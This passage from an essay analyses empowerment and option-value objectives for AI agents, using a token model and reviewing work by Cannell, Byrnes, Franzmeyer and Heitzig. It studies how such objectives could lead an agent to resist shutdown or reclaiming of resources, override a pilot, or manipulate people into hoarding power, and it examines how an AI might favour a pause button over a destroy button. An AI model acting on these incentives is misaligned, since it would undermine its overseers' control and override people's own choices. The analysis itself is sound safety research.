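Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, avoid choosing a single horizon by adding up empowerment over many:

$$\mathfrak{E}_\lambda(s)=\sum_{k=0}^{H}\lambda^k\,\mathfrak{E}_{k+1}(s)$$

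Here *H* is the length of a training episode, and λ (0 < λ ≤ 1) sets how much weight the longer horizons get. In an open room, the corner and the middle may have the same 32-step empowerment, but in one step the agent can reach three squares from the corner and five from the middle. Adding up empowerment across the horizons preserves this difference.

Schneider and colleagues trained agents to maximise this score, then gave them tasks in the same grid world. The agents learned the tasks faster because of the earlier training. This supports Ji and colleagues' case for options as preparation, but here too the agents did the tasks only because the researchers replaced the empowerment score with a reward for doing them.

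With path entropy, the length of the horizon may not affect behaviour. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a particle moves left or right at each time step. Ten steps then give 10 bits of path entropy wherever the particle starts, and twenty steps give 20. *Comment* (2013), a critique of Wissner-Gross and Freer's paper, proves more generally that their force is zero in discrete time if the randomness is the same in every state, so such a particle has no preferred direction, however long the horizon is.

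### What happens to the stock at the end

A distant deadline gives an agent time to build up a large stock. If the deadline is period 100, the agent that gains from spending saves until then and spends about 13,150 tokens at once. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* describes an agent with a fixed lifetime as not caring what happens afterwards, when its owners have presumably retired it. On its last day, such an agent would sell the fire extinguisher if that let it buy more, even though its owners might need it the next day.

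The pure option-maximiser arrives at period 100 with the same 13,150 tokens and no preference about what to do with them. If it breaks ties by doing nothing, it leaves them unspent. If it picks an action at random, it could spend them on almost anything, so its tie-breaking rule matters more when it has gathered more. After the last count, it no longer has a reason to avoid provoking people who could restrict its options, though it has no reason to harm them either.

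The agent's owners could instead arrange to take over the stock at the deadline. The agent loses nothing if they do so just after the last count, so it has no reason to resist, but if they do so just before, it loses 13.68 bits and has a reason to stop them. An agent with a rolling horizon always has another count to come, so it always has that reason.

An agent with a deadline written into its goal doesn't care about what happens after the deadline. But if its goal covers the time after a planned shutdown, being switched off would take away all its future options, so it has the aversion to death described earlier. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, add that an agent with high empowerment should also avoid any course of action likely to narrow its later options.

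In the token model, suppose somebody plans to switch off the pure option-maximiser at the end of period 3, when it has 115.8 tokens. Judging only by its next score, it would give up 115 of them to stay on for one more period, because the remaining 0.8 would still give it 0.85 bits. The agent that gains from spending would give up at most about 5.5 tokens, because one more period of growth is worth no more than that. If delaying the shutdown took more tokens, this agent would spend everything before it was switched off.

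Christov-Moore and colleagues, who include Daniel Polani, one of empowerment's inventors, think it could be good for artificial agents to be mortal. They hypothesise that a vulnerable agent often needs others' help to keep its options open over a long period, which gives it a reason to protect their options too, and they outline ways to study this. If they are right, a fixed deadline could weaken that reason, because the agent would have less time in which to need others as the deadline approached.

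## Mixing option value with other goals

Neither impatience nor deadlines made the pure option-maximiser use its options, because it had no other goal to use them for. A designer could fix this by giving the agent another goal and having it value options alongside that goal. Many people already balance the two. A woman may like having savings but also want a new kitchen, and eventually spend some of her savings on it.

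A *mixed objective* adds a weighted option measure to some other source of value. In the token model, the agent would maximise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(r_t + w\,M_t)$$

Here *rₜ* is what the agent gains by spending in period *t*, *Mₜ* is its option score at the start of that period, and the weight *w* sets how much each bit of options counts. If *w* is zero, the agent cares only about what it gains by spending. If spending never gains it anything, it is a pure option-maximiser again.

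### What it costs to use an option

Suppose that using an option gives the agent a single gain of *r* now and lowers its option score by *L* bits in every later period. The loss counts for *wLγ* next period, *wLγ²* in the period after that, and so on. These losses add up to a fixed amount, and the agent uses the option only if its gain is larger:

$$r > w \times L \times \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

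At a discount factor of 0.9 the fraction is 9, so with a weight of 1 the agent permanently gives up one bit of option value only for a gain of more than 9 units. At 0.99 the gain must exceed 99 units. An agent with no discounting and no deadline refuses every one-off gain that would permanently reduce its options.

In the token model without growth, 100 unspent tokens remain 100. Suppose each token buys a cup of tea worth one unit of value, the weight is 1, and the agent has a discount factor of 0.9. Spending the first token lowers the score by 0.014 bits, a total loss of 0.13 units. The loss grows with each further token, because each is a larger share of what remains. Going from 13 tokens to 12 loses 0.96 units, slightly less than the tea is worth. Going from 12 to 11 would lose 1.04, so the agent buys 88 cups of tea in period 0 and keeps 12 tokens for ever.

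An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 buys no tea. Its first token would cost 1.42 units, so it keeps all 100.

| Discount factor | Tokens it never spends, at weight 1 | Weight above which it spends nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 5 | 17.4 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 7.7 |
| 0.95 | 26 | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.70 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 0.07 |

Neither agent is merely putting off its purchases. Comparing a purchase now with the same purchase next period gives the same threshold, so a token that isn't worth spending today won't be worth spending tomorrow either.

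A mixed objective can therefore leave a reserve that the agent never spends, and the more patient the agent is, the smaller the weight on option value needed to make it hoard. This is a problem for a designer who wants a patient agent, for example one that will save for a valuable medicine 50 periods away. If she raises the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 without changing the weight, an agent that used to spend most of its tokens stops spending altogether.

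Patience has this effect because spending a token brings a one-time gain but a lasting loss of option value. If the gain lasts too, patience raises both. Suppose each token buys a lamp that provides 0.02 units of value in every period from now on. The agent then keeps 64 tokens at a discount factor of 0.9 and 70 at 0.99. So a patient mixed agent may be quite willing to spend tokens on lasting benefits, such as street lights, while refusing to spend them on one-time benefits, such as a cup of tea.

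If tokens also grow by 5% a period and the discount factor is 0.9, the agent keeps about 23 tokens. Roughly like a university with an endowment, it spends only the growth, which is a little over one token a period.

The agent would spend some of its reserve on something valuable enough. If each of the 12 remaining tokens could buy something worth 2 units, the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would spend 6 of them, and it would spend its last token on anything worth more than 9 units. But it keeps all 12 even if it is certain that nothing better than tea will ever be for sale. In that case nobody will ever use them, and on the revised premise they are worthless.

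### Robots with a reward and an option bonus

Researchers have built agents with mixed objectives, mostly because they hoped empowerment would speed up reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019) weighted the reward by α and an empowerment term by β. One version of the term gave the agent credit for the control it actually exerted, and the other for being in a state that offered control.

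In their grid worlds, weighting empowerment and weighting reward gave high values to different squares. In one, an agent has to reach a goal square, which ends the episode. With all the weight on empowerment, the middle of each room and the door between the rooms had high values, while the goal had a low one because an agent can do nothing once the episode is over. With all the weight on reward, the squares near the goal had the highest values.

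The results on simulated robots were mixed. Both versions learned to balance and swing up pendulums faster than the methods Leibfried and colleagues compared them with. One gave an early advantage in teaching a four-legged "ant" to move, and the other helped a humanoid and a hopping robot. But the first version wasn't consistently better than soft actor-critic, then a leading method, and adding the empowerment bonus to soft actor-critic didn't always help. Leibfried and colleagues attributed this to rewards that are sometimes high where empowerment is low, and suggested that later work change the weights during training.

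Their weights were 10 for reward and 0.1 for empowerment, and the robots had a discount factor of 0.99. By the spending rule, a permanent loss of one unit of empowerment would subtract 0.1 × 99, or 9.9, which almost cancels a one-off reward of 1 (worth 10 after weighting). The preference for the task could therefore be much weaker than the hundred-to-one ratio of the weights suggests. This problem seldom arose because the robots could earn rewards continually. In a task with a single reward at the end, the same weights could make an agent hesitate to collect it.

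Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) give a good example of an option being used up in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*. They trained a program to estimate empowerment from recordings of earlier behaviour and applied it to a simulated ant with a football. The ant's empowerment rose as it walked up to the ball, fell sharply when it kicked the ball, stayed low while the ball rolled away, and peaked just before the next kick. An ant that maximised only empowerment would have good reason to stand with the ball at its feet, but the task was to get the ball to a goal.

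Garg and colleagues warn that an agent with empowerment simply added to its reward may refuse to leave high-empowerment states. They therefore based the bonus on the highest empowerment that the ant reached at any time in the episode:

$$\text{bonus} = \beta \max_{0\le k\le T}\hat{\mathfrak{E}}(s_k)$$

The hat marks an estimate, and *T* is the end of the episode. Because the maximum covers the past as well as the future, an ant that has reached the ball keeps its credit after kicking the ball. Scored this way, the agent in the token model would keep the credit for its 100 tokens after spending them, so it would buy 100 cups of tea.

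The researchers compared agents with and without the bonus on nine combinations of task and recorded data, including mazes, football and moving a cube with a robot arm. The bonus improved learning on five of the nine and made little difference on the rest. This is decent evidence that valuing options helps an agent navigate, although the researchers tried several weights for each combination and reported the best. On the cube task, a weight of 10 worked well and a weight of 3 barely helped. They conclude that the bonus has to be large enough to attract the agent to high-empowerment states without dominating its objective.

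Empowerment seems to help more when the agent still has something to find. Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, trained an agent's main policy on the task reward alone. The policy then suggested several actions, and a separate setting determined how strongly the agent favoured the one with the most empowerment. Favouring empowerment helped a point that had to travel to a target, but made things worse for a pole that started upright and only had to stay there. With this design, a designer can change the setting without retraining the agent.

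### Caps, reserves and fading bonuses

A designer who likes the idea of a mixed objective but not the permanent hoard has several alternatives to a fixed weight. She can set a cap above which options stop counting. She can drop the option score and require the agent to keep a minimum reserve. Or she can let the weight fade to zero. Here is what each does in the token model without growth:

| Design | Tokens kept at discount factor 0.9 | Tokens kept at 0.99 |
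| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed weight of 1 | 12 | 100 |
| Weight of 1, but tokens beyond the 20th don't count | 12 | 20 |
| Minimum reserve of 12 tokens, no option score | 12 | 12 |
| Weight falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 100 periods | 12 at first, none after period 88 | 100 at first, none after period 98 |

A cap works much better here than it did for the pure option-maximiser, which had no reason to spend its surplus. An agent that also wants tea spends everything above the cap. The cap also protects against a badly chosen weight, since the patient agent keeps 20 tokens whether the weight is 1 or 1,000. But as with the earlier ceiling, a risk of losing tokens would make the agent keep more. Leibfried and colleagues used a kind of cap in their robot experiments, cutting off the empowerment bonus at 20.

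With a minimum reserve, the agent's patience no longer matters. The agent also has no reason to gather more than 12 tokens just to hold them, although it may still gather more to buy tea. The drawback is that the rule has no exceptions. The agent with a fixed weight would give up its last token for a gain of 10, but the agent with a required reserve would let a patient die rather than spend any of its last 12 tokens. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which emergencies justify using the reserve, or be available to give permission.

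*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that adding a weighted bonus can amount to solving a problem with a constraint, with the weight acting as the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. In the token model, a designer who wanted a 12-token reserve could get it with a weight of about 1 at a discount factor of 0.9, or about 0.09 at 0.99. If she imposed the reserve as a constraint instead, she wouldn't need to work out the right weight.

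The constraint can also be reversed to protect the task from the option term. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) requires the agent with the bonus to earn as much task reward as the best agent without it. If several policies meet this standard, the agent can use the bonus to choose among them. Nobody knows beforehand how much the best agent would earn, so the method has to estimate this during training. In the token model, the requirement would make the agent spend all 100 tokens at once, because keeping even one would reduce what it gets from tea. This would eliminate the hoard, along with any protection it might have offered.

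*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gets a similar result by changing the form of the bonus. It builds on a method by Ng, Harada and Russell that pays the agent for moving to a better-scoring state and charges it for moving to a worse one:

$$\text{bonus}_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Φ is the score of a state, which could be its empowerment. Over a long run, the bonus's positive and negative amounts cancel, leaving a total that depends only on where the agent started. The bonus can therefore guide learning without changing which behaviour is best. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* extends this guarantee to other kinds of bonus, and notes that reducing an ordinary bonus's weight until the problem disappears offers no such guarantee in general. In the token model, for example, a weight of 0.1 leaves no reserve at a discount factor of 0.9, but a reserve of 13 tokens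 at 0.99.

If the weight on option value fades over time, the agent eventually spends its whole reserve. The patient agent in the table starts buying tea in period 29 and spends its last token in period 98. Garg and colleagues reduced their bonus to zero by the middle of training and found that this worked better than keeping it constant. Schneider and colleagues switched from empowerment to task rewards in a single step.

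The designer has to arrange this fading, because an option score won't necessarily shrink as the agent learns. A novelty bonus wears off with repeated visits, but a junction in a maze offers as many routes on the thousandth visit as on the first. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration* warns that a persistent bonus may bias an agent away from the best solution to its task.

Fading out the option term suits a training run with a definite end better than an agent that will work for years. Kobayashi criticises the common practice of gradually reducing the randomness in an agent's behaviour because it works badly if the agent's surroundings keep changing. Fading out an option term has the same problem. If the term's weight reaches zero in period 100 and the agent's goal changes in period 101, the agent has no reserve of options left.

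### An agent that approaches its reward goal

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) describes an agent that seeks empowerment and still ends up behaving as its reward goal requires. The paper starts from AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable world it might be in and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real machine could perform the computation this requires. A variant called Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan.

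They add a term to Self-AIXI that measures how far its current policy is from the optimal one, and interpret this term as part of an estimate of empowerment. In outline, their equation is

$$\text{estimated empowerment} = \text{empowerment} - D(\pi^*\,\|\,\zeta)$$

Here π\* is the optimal policy, ζ is the agent's current mixture of policies, and *D* measures the difference between them. As the agent learns, *D* shrinks towards zero and the agent's expected reward approaches AIXI's. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an empowerment bonus needn't prevent an agent from reaching the best performance in the long run.

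The convergence result may well hold under its assumptions, which include unlimited computing power and that the true world is among those the agent considers possible. But it doesn't solve the problem for a mixed objective with a fixed weight. The term that shrinks to zero measures the distance between two policies. When it reaches zero, the estimate of empowerment matches the true value, but the agent needn't have gained any options. An option score like the one in the token model doesn't shrink in this way. The agent with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps its 12 tokens however long it goes on learning, because keeping them is the best way to pursue its goal.

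### What the reply concedes

In all these designs, what the agent uses its options for depends on the other goal. The agent buys 88 cups of tea because it values tea. If burning a token had that value instead, it would burn 88 tokens. The option term affects how many tokens the agent spends and may favour purchases that leave more options, but it can't make tea itself more valuable than ash.

Supporters of option-maximising therefore have to concede that when an agent with a mixed objective uses its options well, another goal is directing it, and future freedom of action is no longer its only top-level goal. This is a serious concession for Wissner-Gross, who stressed that his software needed no explicit goal. It matters much less for Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who recommended empowerment only when everything else is equal, and for Cannell, who would combine empowerment with learned human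 values.

Some objectives that look pure may already be mixtures. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that occupancy agents behave purposefully only because of a survival constraint hidden in how their designers divide the world into actions and states. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues would presumably answer that survival follows from the goal of varied future behaviour. Active inference is more openly a mixture because it includes preset preferences.

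The option term can still be useful, because the agent's other goal may be wrong. Designers sometimes ask for the wrong thing, and people change their minds. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 buys tea worth one unit a cup, and there is a 10% chance that next period its owners will correct its goal and ask for medicine worth 20 units a token. The agent's current goal doesn't account for that possibility.

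| Agent | Spends on tea now | Keeps for next period | Expected value today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants only tea | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Wants tea, with options at weight 1 | 88 | 12 | 109.6 |
| Knows about the 10% chance and plans for it | 0 | 100 | 261 |

The expected values count only tea and medicine. The mixed agent does better than the one that wants only tea, even though neither foresaw the correction. If the correction comes, medicine is valuable enough for the mixed agent to spend all 12 tokens. If no correction comes, it never spends the tokens it kept as protection. Keeping the reserve raises expected value if the chance of a correction is above about 5.6%, and lowers it below that.

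The agent in the last row does far better because it decides whether to keep tokens by weighing the chance that its goal is wrong against what it would lose by waiting. If no correction comes in the next period, it buys its tea then. The mixed agent keeps 12 tokens whatever that chance is, because the number depends on its option weight and its patience. If an agent already plans for changes in its goal, adding an option score may count the usefulness of the same options twice. The option term is most useful when neither the agent nor its designer can say how the goal might be wrong, and in that case a small weight with a cap seems safest to me.

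## When the options belong to people who will use them

The agents described so far collected options for themselves, so a designer who wanted them to use those options had to give them a reason. People already have reasons, so an AI system could maximise their options instead of its own and let them choose which to use, much as a grandparent pays into a child's savings account without deciding what the money is for.

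This proposal satisfies the revised premise, since the options belong to someone who might use them for an end. But if the AI scores itself by the options people hold, its score usually falls when they use them.

### Cannell's argument

Jacob Cannell argued for this kind of AI in 2022 in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. People want different things, and their goals will change, but nearly all of them will do better in the long run with health, knowledge, money and allies. The best plans for most long-term goals therefore start with gaining power. An AI that gains power on people's behalf serves whatever they turn out to want, without needing a detailed model of their values.

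Cannell adds that a selfish AI and an altruistic one could share almost all of their design. Both would predict possible futures, pick out an agent in each and estimate how much power that agent has. The selfish AI would pick itself and the altruistic AI would pick somebody else.

In a comment on the essay, he writes the claim about plans as a limit, which in simplified notation is

$$\lim_{\beta\to1}\ \text{plan}\Big(\sum_t \beta^t P(w_t)\Big)\;\approx\;\text{plan}\Big(\sum_t \beta^t V(w_t)\Big)$$

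Here *wₜ* is the state of the world at time *t*, *P* is the person's power in that state, *V* is how much she values the state, and β is the discount factor. As β approaches 1, the plan that gives her the most power and the plan that gives her the most of what she values should become the same. Cannell claims this for a wide class of values but not all, since it fails, for example, for someone who wants to die.

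In the token model, suppose a woman's 100 tokens grow by 5% a period, so that she has 265 by period 20, when she will need them all for a medical treatment. Like the two agents compared earlier, an AI that shares her goal and an AI that maximises her options behave identically until period 20. At that point, the option-maximising AI would prefer that she keep the tokens.

The plans match on 20 decisions out of 21. If the treatment were available only in period 100, they would match on 100 out of 101, so Cannell is right that long-term plans look increasingly alike. But the woman gets nothing from saving except the chance to make the last decision, where the plans differ, so a longer horizon postpones the difference without making it less important.

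### The exchange with Steiner and Byrnes

Charlie Steiner, whom Byrnes credits with the objection, compared a person's changing values to water running downhill. Some water ends up in a nearby pond, but a great many rivers lead to the ocean, and "being in the ocean means forgetting where you started." He argued that an AI that only wanted him to be powerful would oppose whatever he wanted power for, because he might use up his power on it, and would prefer to persuade or rewrite him into wanting power for its own sake.

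Cannell answered that the path to power is also the best long-term path for any reasonable set of values, and that the two differ only when planning horizons are short or discount rates are high. He accepted that the difference could be significant and suggested using learned human values to cover the short term. He also expected the AI to make people powerful mainly by improving its own abilities, and said it couldn't change the people themselves much because it had to preserve their identity.

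Steiner replied that an AI would treat identity as a constraint on its search. It would look for the version with the most control among those that still counted as him. Cannell insisted that the AI would have no incentive to change people's long-term goals, though it might have an incentive to change their discount rate to match its own.

That exception matters more than Cannell allows. In the earlier discounting example, a small increase in patience turned an agent that spent at once into one that waited for ever. An AI could likewise make a person patient enough never to spend, without changing her view of what is worth buying.

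Steven Byrnes agreed with Steiner and compared two cases. In the first, the AI gathers resources on Monday and hands them over on Tuesday for the person to use for the rest of her life. In the second, it brainwashes her on Monday into being hungrier for power, so that from Tuesday onwards she is better at gathering resources herself. Byrnes thought the first was good and the second bad, and didn't see how an empowerment formula would distinguish them.

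Cannell granted that long horizons favour saving and investing over spending. He said that if this was a problem, designers could match the AI's discount rate to the human one or add learned human values for the short term. He also thought an AI far more capable than people would make them rich directly, because that would work better than brainwashing them into making themselves rich.

### A person who plans to spend 90 tokens

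Suppose a woman has 100 tokens that don't grow and plans to spend 90 of them on a holiday. The AI scores itself by applying the usual option measure to her tokens.

| What the AI does | Tokens she has left afterwards | AI's score in each later period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 | 3.46 bits |
| Gives her 20 tokens | 30 | 4.95 bits |
| Talks her out of the holiday | 100 | 6.66 bits |
| Gives her 20 tokens and talks her out of the holiday | 120 | 6.92 bits |

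Talking her out of the holiday raises the AI's score by 3.20 bits in every later period. The AI is hoarding on another person's behalf, because it scores higher if she never uses her tokens.

The conflict arises only if the AI can influence what she chooses. If all it can do is add to her tokens, only the first two rows are open to it. It gives her the 20 tokens, which she is glad to have, and she still goes on holiday. But an AI that answers questions or gives advice has more influence than that.

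Even gifts can influence her. If she always spends nine-tenths of what she has, a gift of 20 tokens before she books leaves her with 12 afterwards, while the same gift after she has booked leaves her with 30. An AI that could choose when to give would wait until she had booked. The conflict disappears completely only if the AI's gifts don't affect how much she spends.

An AI with several people to help could favour hoarders without influencing anyone. Suppose it has 20 tokens to give away today and must choose between two people with 100 tokens each. One will spend everything she has by tonight, including the gift, and the other never spends anything. The AI gives the tokens to the hoarder because that adds 0.26 bits a period to later scores, while giving them to the spender adds nothing.

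### Do Cannell's replies work?

Making people richer can compete with brainwashing, as Cannell says, but only if the AI can make them much richer. Suppose the woman in Byrnes's example has 100 tokens, and the AI can spend Monday either earning her another 100 or turning her into a miser. On Tuesday she will spend nine-tenths of her tokens unless she has become a miser. Earning the extra tokens leaves her with 20, for a score of 4.39 bits, while turning her into a miser leaves her with her original 100, for a score of 6.66 bits. To match that score by earning, the AI would have to make her ten times richer in a day.

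A very capable AI might manage that. But it could then also turn her into a miser, and its incentive to do so wouldn't shrink as she got richer. With a logarithmic score, stopping someone from spending nine-tenths of a large fortune is worth about 3.3 bits a period, however large the fortune is.

Giving the AI the same discount rate as humans doesn't help, because discounting only shrinks the loss from spending, as it did for an agent with its own tokens. The AI loses 28.8 bits in total from the holiday at a discount factor of 0.9, and 3.2 bits at 0.5. Cannell says a matched AI would want people to give up some long-term options for short-term ones, but the woman wants to give up options for the holiday itself.

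Learned human values are a better answer because they give the AI a reason to let her go. If the AI values her holiday enough to meet the spending thresholds that apply to any mixed objective, it will accept the loss of options.

Cannell intends these learned values to cover only the short term, but everything people do with their power is short-term when they do it. The treatment that the woman buys in period 20 is a long-term goal in period 0, when the AI only has to save for it. When she wants to pay for it, it has become a short-term goal, and the AI must have learned her values well enough to approve the purchase. So the learned values govern every use of power, while empowerment governs the saving. Cannell thinks short-term values are much easier to model because errors build up over longer periods. That is plausible, but the AI still needs a fairly good model of what people want.

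Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, suspects that a good enough model would make the empowerment part unnecessary or even harmful, since an AI that wanted people to flourish could work out that they need power. The article, which also includes Cannell's responses, restates the original objection by distinguishing what people want for its own sake, such as friendship, beauty and fun, from the power that helps them get it. An AI that maximised people's power would not want them to "cash in" that power for the things they value.

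In a footnote, Byrnes explains how an AI that wants people to be powerful could stop them from using their power. Anyone who is powerful now can choose not to be powerful later, for instance by spending their money. So an AI that always wants people to be powerful later never wants them to be powerful now.

Cannell responds by choosing a date. Suppose it becomes possible in 2048 to upload people's minds to computers, and designers build an AI to maximise people's power in that year. Its objective won't depend on how people use their power in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this would avoid the particular problem he had raised.

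A fixed date works better here than it did for an agent that collects options for itself. That agent had no reason to use its options even after the last count, but the woman with the growing tokens does. If the AI counts only what she holds at the start of period 20, she can buy her treatment immediately afterwards.

Until then, the AI still has a reason to stop her from spending. If she needs 90 tokens for an operation in period 5, paying for it cuts the AI's score in period 20 from 8.06 bits to 6.31. Cannell also suggests replacing the single date with a continuous schedule, combined with a learned discount rate and learned short-term values. Such a schedule restores the incentive to discourage spending at every date except the last, so it relies on the learned values to outweigh it.

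Byrnes also worries that in the years before the handover, an AI maximising people's power might replace their feelings of trust and friendship with a system of automated contracts, if the contracts worked better. Cannell expects learned short-term values and a cautious definition of humanity to prevent this. These safeguards are sensible, but they don't come from the goal of maximising power.

### Assistants in simple worlds

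Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained assistants to maximise the choices of another agent, which they call the leader. In their grid worlds, the leader has already learned to go for an apple. The assistant gets no reward for the apple and isn't told that the leader is after it. Its score depends on how many places the leader can reach within a certain number of steps, or on how varied those places are.

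In one world, a door between the leader and the apple stays open only while the assistant stands on a switch. The researchers tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. With longer horizons and the higher discount factor, the assistant stood on the switch and the leader got the apple, but with shorter horizons and the lower factor, the assistant did nothing useful.

In another world, the apple is at the closed end of a corridor that the leader can enter without help. The assistant kept out of the way when it had a long horizon and the higher discount factor. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, it blocked the entrance, because the leader would have had fewer places to go inside the corridor.

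This is Steiner's objection on a small scale, and giving the assistant a longer horizon solved it. But the leader could walk out of the corridor again, so an assistant that looked far enough ahead would see that the leader lost few options by going in. If the corridor had been one-way, like the trapdoor into the cellar described earlier, looking further ahead would have given the assistant more reason to block it. Eating the apple also leaves the leader free to go anywhere else. The experiments show that these assistants remove obstacles, but not that they would let a leader use something up.

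The assistants also did well in two more complex games. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the assistant helped the leader about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward. In the other, a game of tag, three assistants protected the leader from its pursuers better than assistants trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this was because the three assistants got feedback at every step from how much choice the leader had, whereas those trained on its reward were penalised only when the leader was caught.

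For these two games, the researchers used a simpler score that measures how unpredictable the leader's next move is. It was a reasonable guide in their tests. In the apple game, it averaged 55% of its maximum when the leader had a cooperative partner and 19% when the partner acted at random. But a leader that has decided what to do is predictable, so an assistant trained to maximise this score could raise it by keeping the leader undecided.

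Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested an earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment. With this method, the assistant opened the door only when the horizon was 3 steps, and it blocked the corridor at horizons of 3 and 12. They suspect the method's score included some of the assistant's own empowerment.

Another commenter on Cannell's essay pointed out that the same method had failed in a moon-landing game. With too much weight on human empowerment, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered instead of landing. Cannell replied that the game was too short to be a fair test. If fuel were limited and the pilot could live on the surface for years, landing would give her the most options. That is probably true, but the copilot would then value landing only for the options it brought later. It would still resist a pilot who wanted to land somewhere with a beautiful view and no way back.

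### Counting only what people could really get

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by the goals she could reach, given what she knows, how reliably she chooses and what the AI would actually do:

$$W_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

Here *V* is the probability that person *h*, starting from state *s*, would reach goal *g* if she had that goal. An exponent ζ above 1 favours reliable outcomes, and the suggested value is 2. Someone who is certain to reach whichever of eight goals she chooses has 3 bits of power.

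In the token example, an AI that prevented every purchase could still claim 6.66 bits for the woman if it counted her tokens. Heitzig and Potham's formula doesn't count options that the AI would never let her use. It would give her zero bits, because keeping all her tokens would be the only outcome she could reach.

Their AI also assumes that people's goals may change at any time, and gives every possible goal the same probability whatever it has said to them. It therefore can't expect to gain by making someone want less, which removes the incentive that worried Steiner and Byrnes. But a persuasive AI could make this assumption about people false.

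Another comment on Cannell's essay shows why it matters what people know. An AI could put someone in front of a machine that encrypts her actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. If there were eight possible fates, she would have 3 bits of empowerment but no idea which action led to which fate. By Heitzig and Potham's measure, with ζ at 2, she would have −3 bits, the lowest possible score for eight goals.

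The same feature limits how many options the AI offers. Suppose each item on a menu fulfils a different goal, and a person finds it harder to pick the right one as the menu gets longer. If her choices are moderately reliable (a rationality setting of 3 in the model), the best menu has about 19 items. She picks correctly from it 53% of the time and has 2.4 bits of power, compared with 17% and 1.5 bits for a menu of 100.

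Heitzig and Potham also give more weight to people with less power. No gain to someone who already has at least one bit can make up for taking another person's last bit. In the earlier example, once the spender had nothing left, their AI would give the 20 tokens to her rather than to the miser.

Using an option can still lower the score. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* presents a revised version of the objective in which a goal the person has already reached counts as 1. Suppose a diner can have salad, have steak or go without, and her discount factor is 0.99. Before she orders, going without counts as 1 and each meal counts as 0.99 because it is one step away. With ζ at 2, she has 1.57 bits. Once she has eaten the salad, only the salad counts and she has zero bits. If the AI were certain to refuse her order, she would have zero bits from the start.

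The AI therefore does better by being willing to serve her than by refusing outright, but better still by serving her later. Heitzig and Potham describe an AI that sometimes asks for confirmation before obeying an order, partly to catch mistakes and partly because delaying an irreversible action leaves the person with a choice for longer. They argue that it eventually obeys, since otherwise she would never have had the choice. In one small model with a 10% error rate, an AI that gives no weight to later power asks twice, and a more patient AI would ask more often.

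Each time a patient AI decides whether to ask the diner again, obeying would end the diner's choice. If it kept reconsidering, it might keep making the diner wait, as the agents with rolling horizons kept postponing. Heitzig and Potham give their AI a reason to make binding commitments and don't have it always take the highest-scoring action. Both features could limit the delays, but their only simulation doesn't test whether they would. In all five training runs, a robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved aside for a person, but the person used nothing up by walking through.

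Some of the other behaviour they predict is closer to hoarding options on people's behalf. The AI would give people the means to harm themselves only if it thought they probably wouldn't use them. If it had a pause button and a destroy button, it would generally enable only the pause button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It would enable the destroy button as an extra option only if it thought people were very unlikely to press it.
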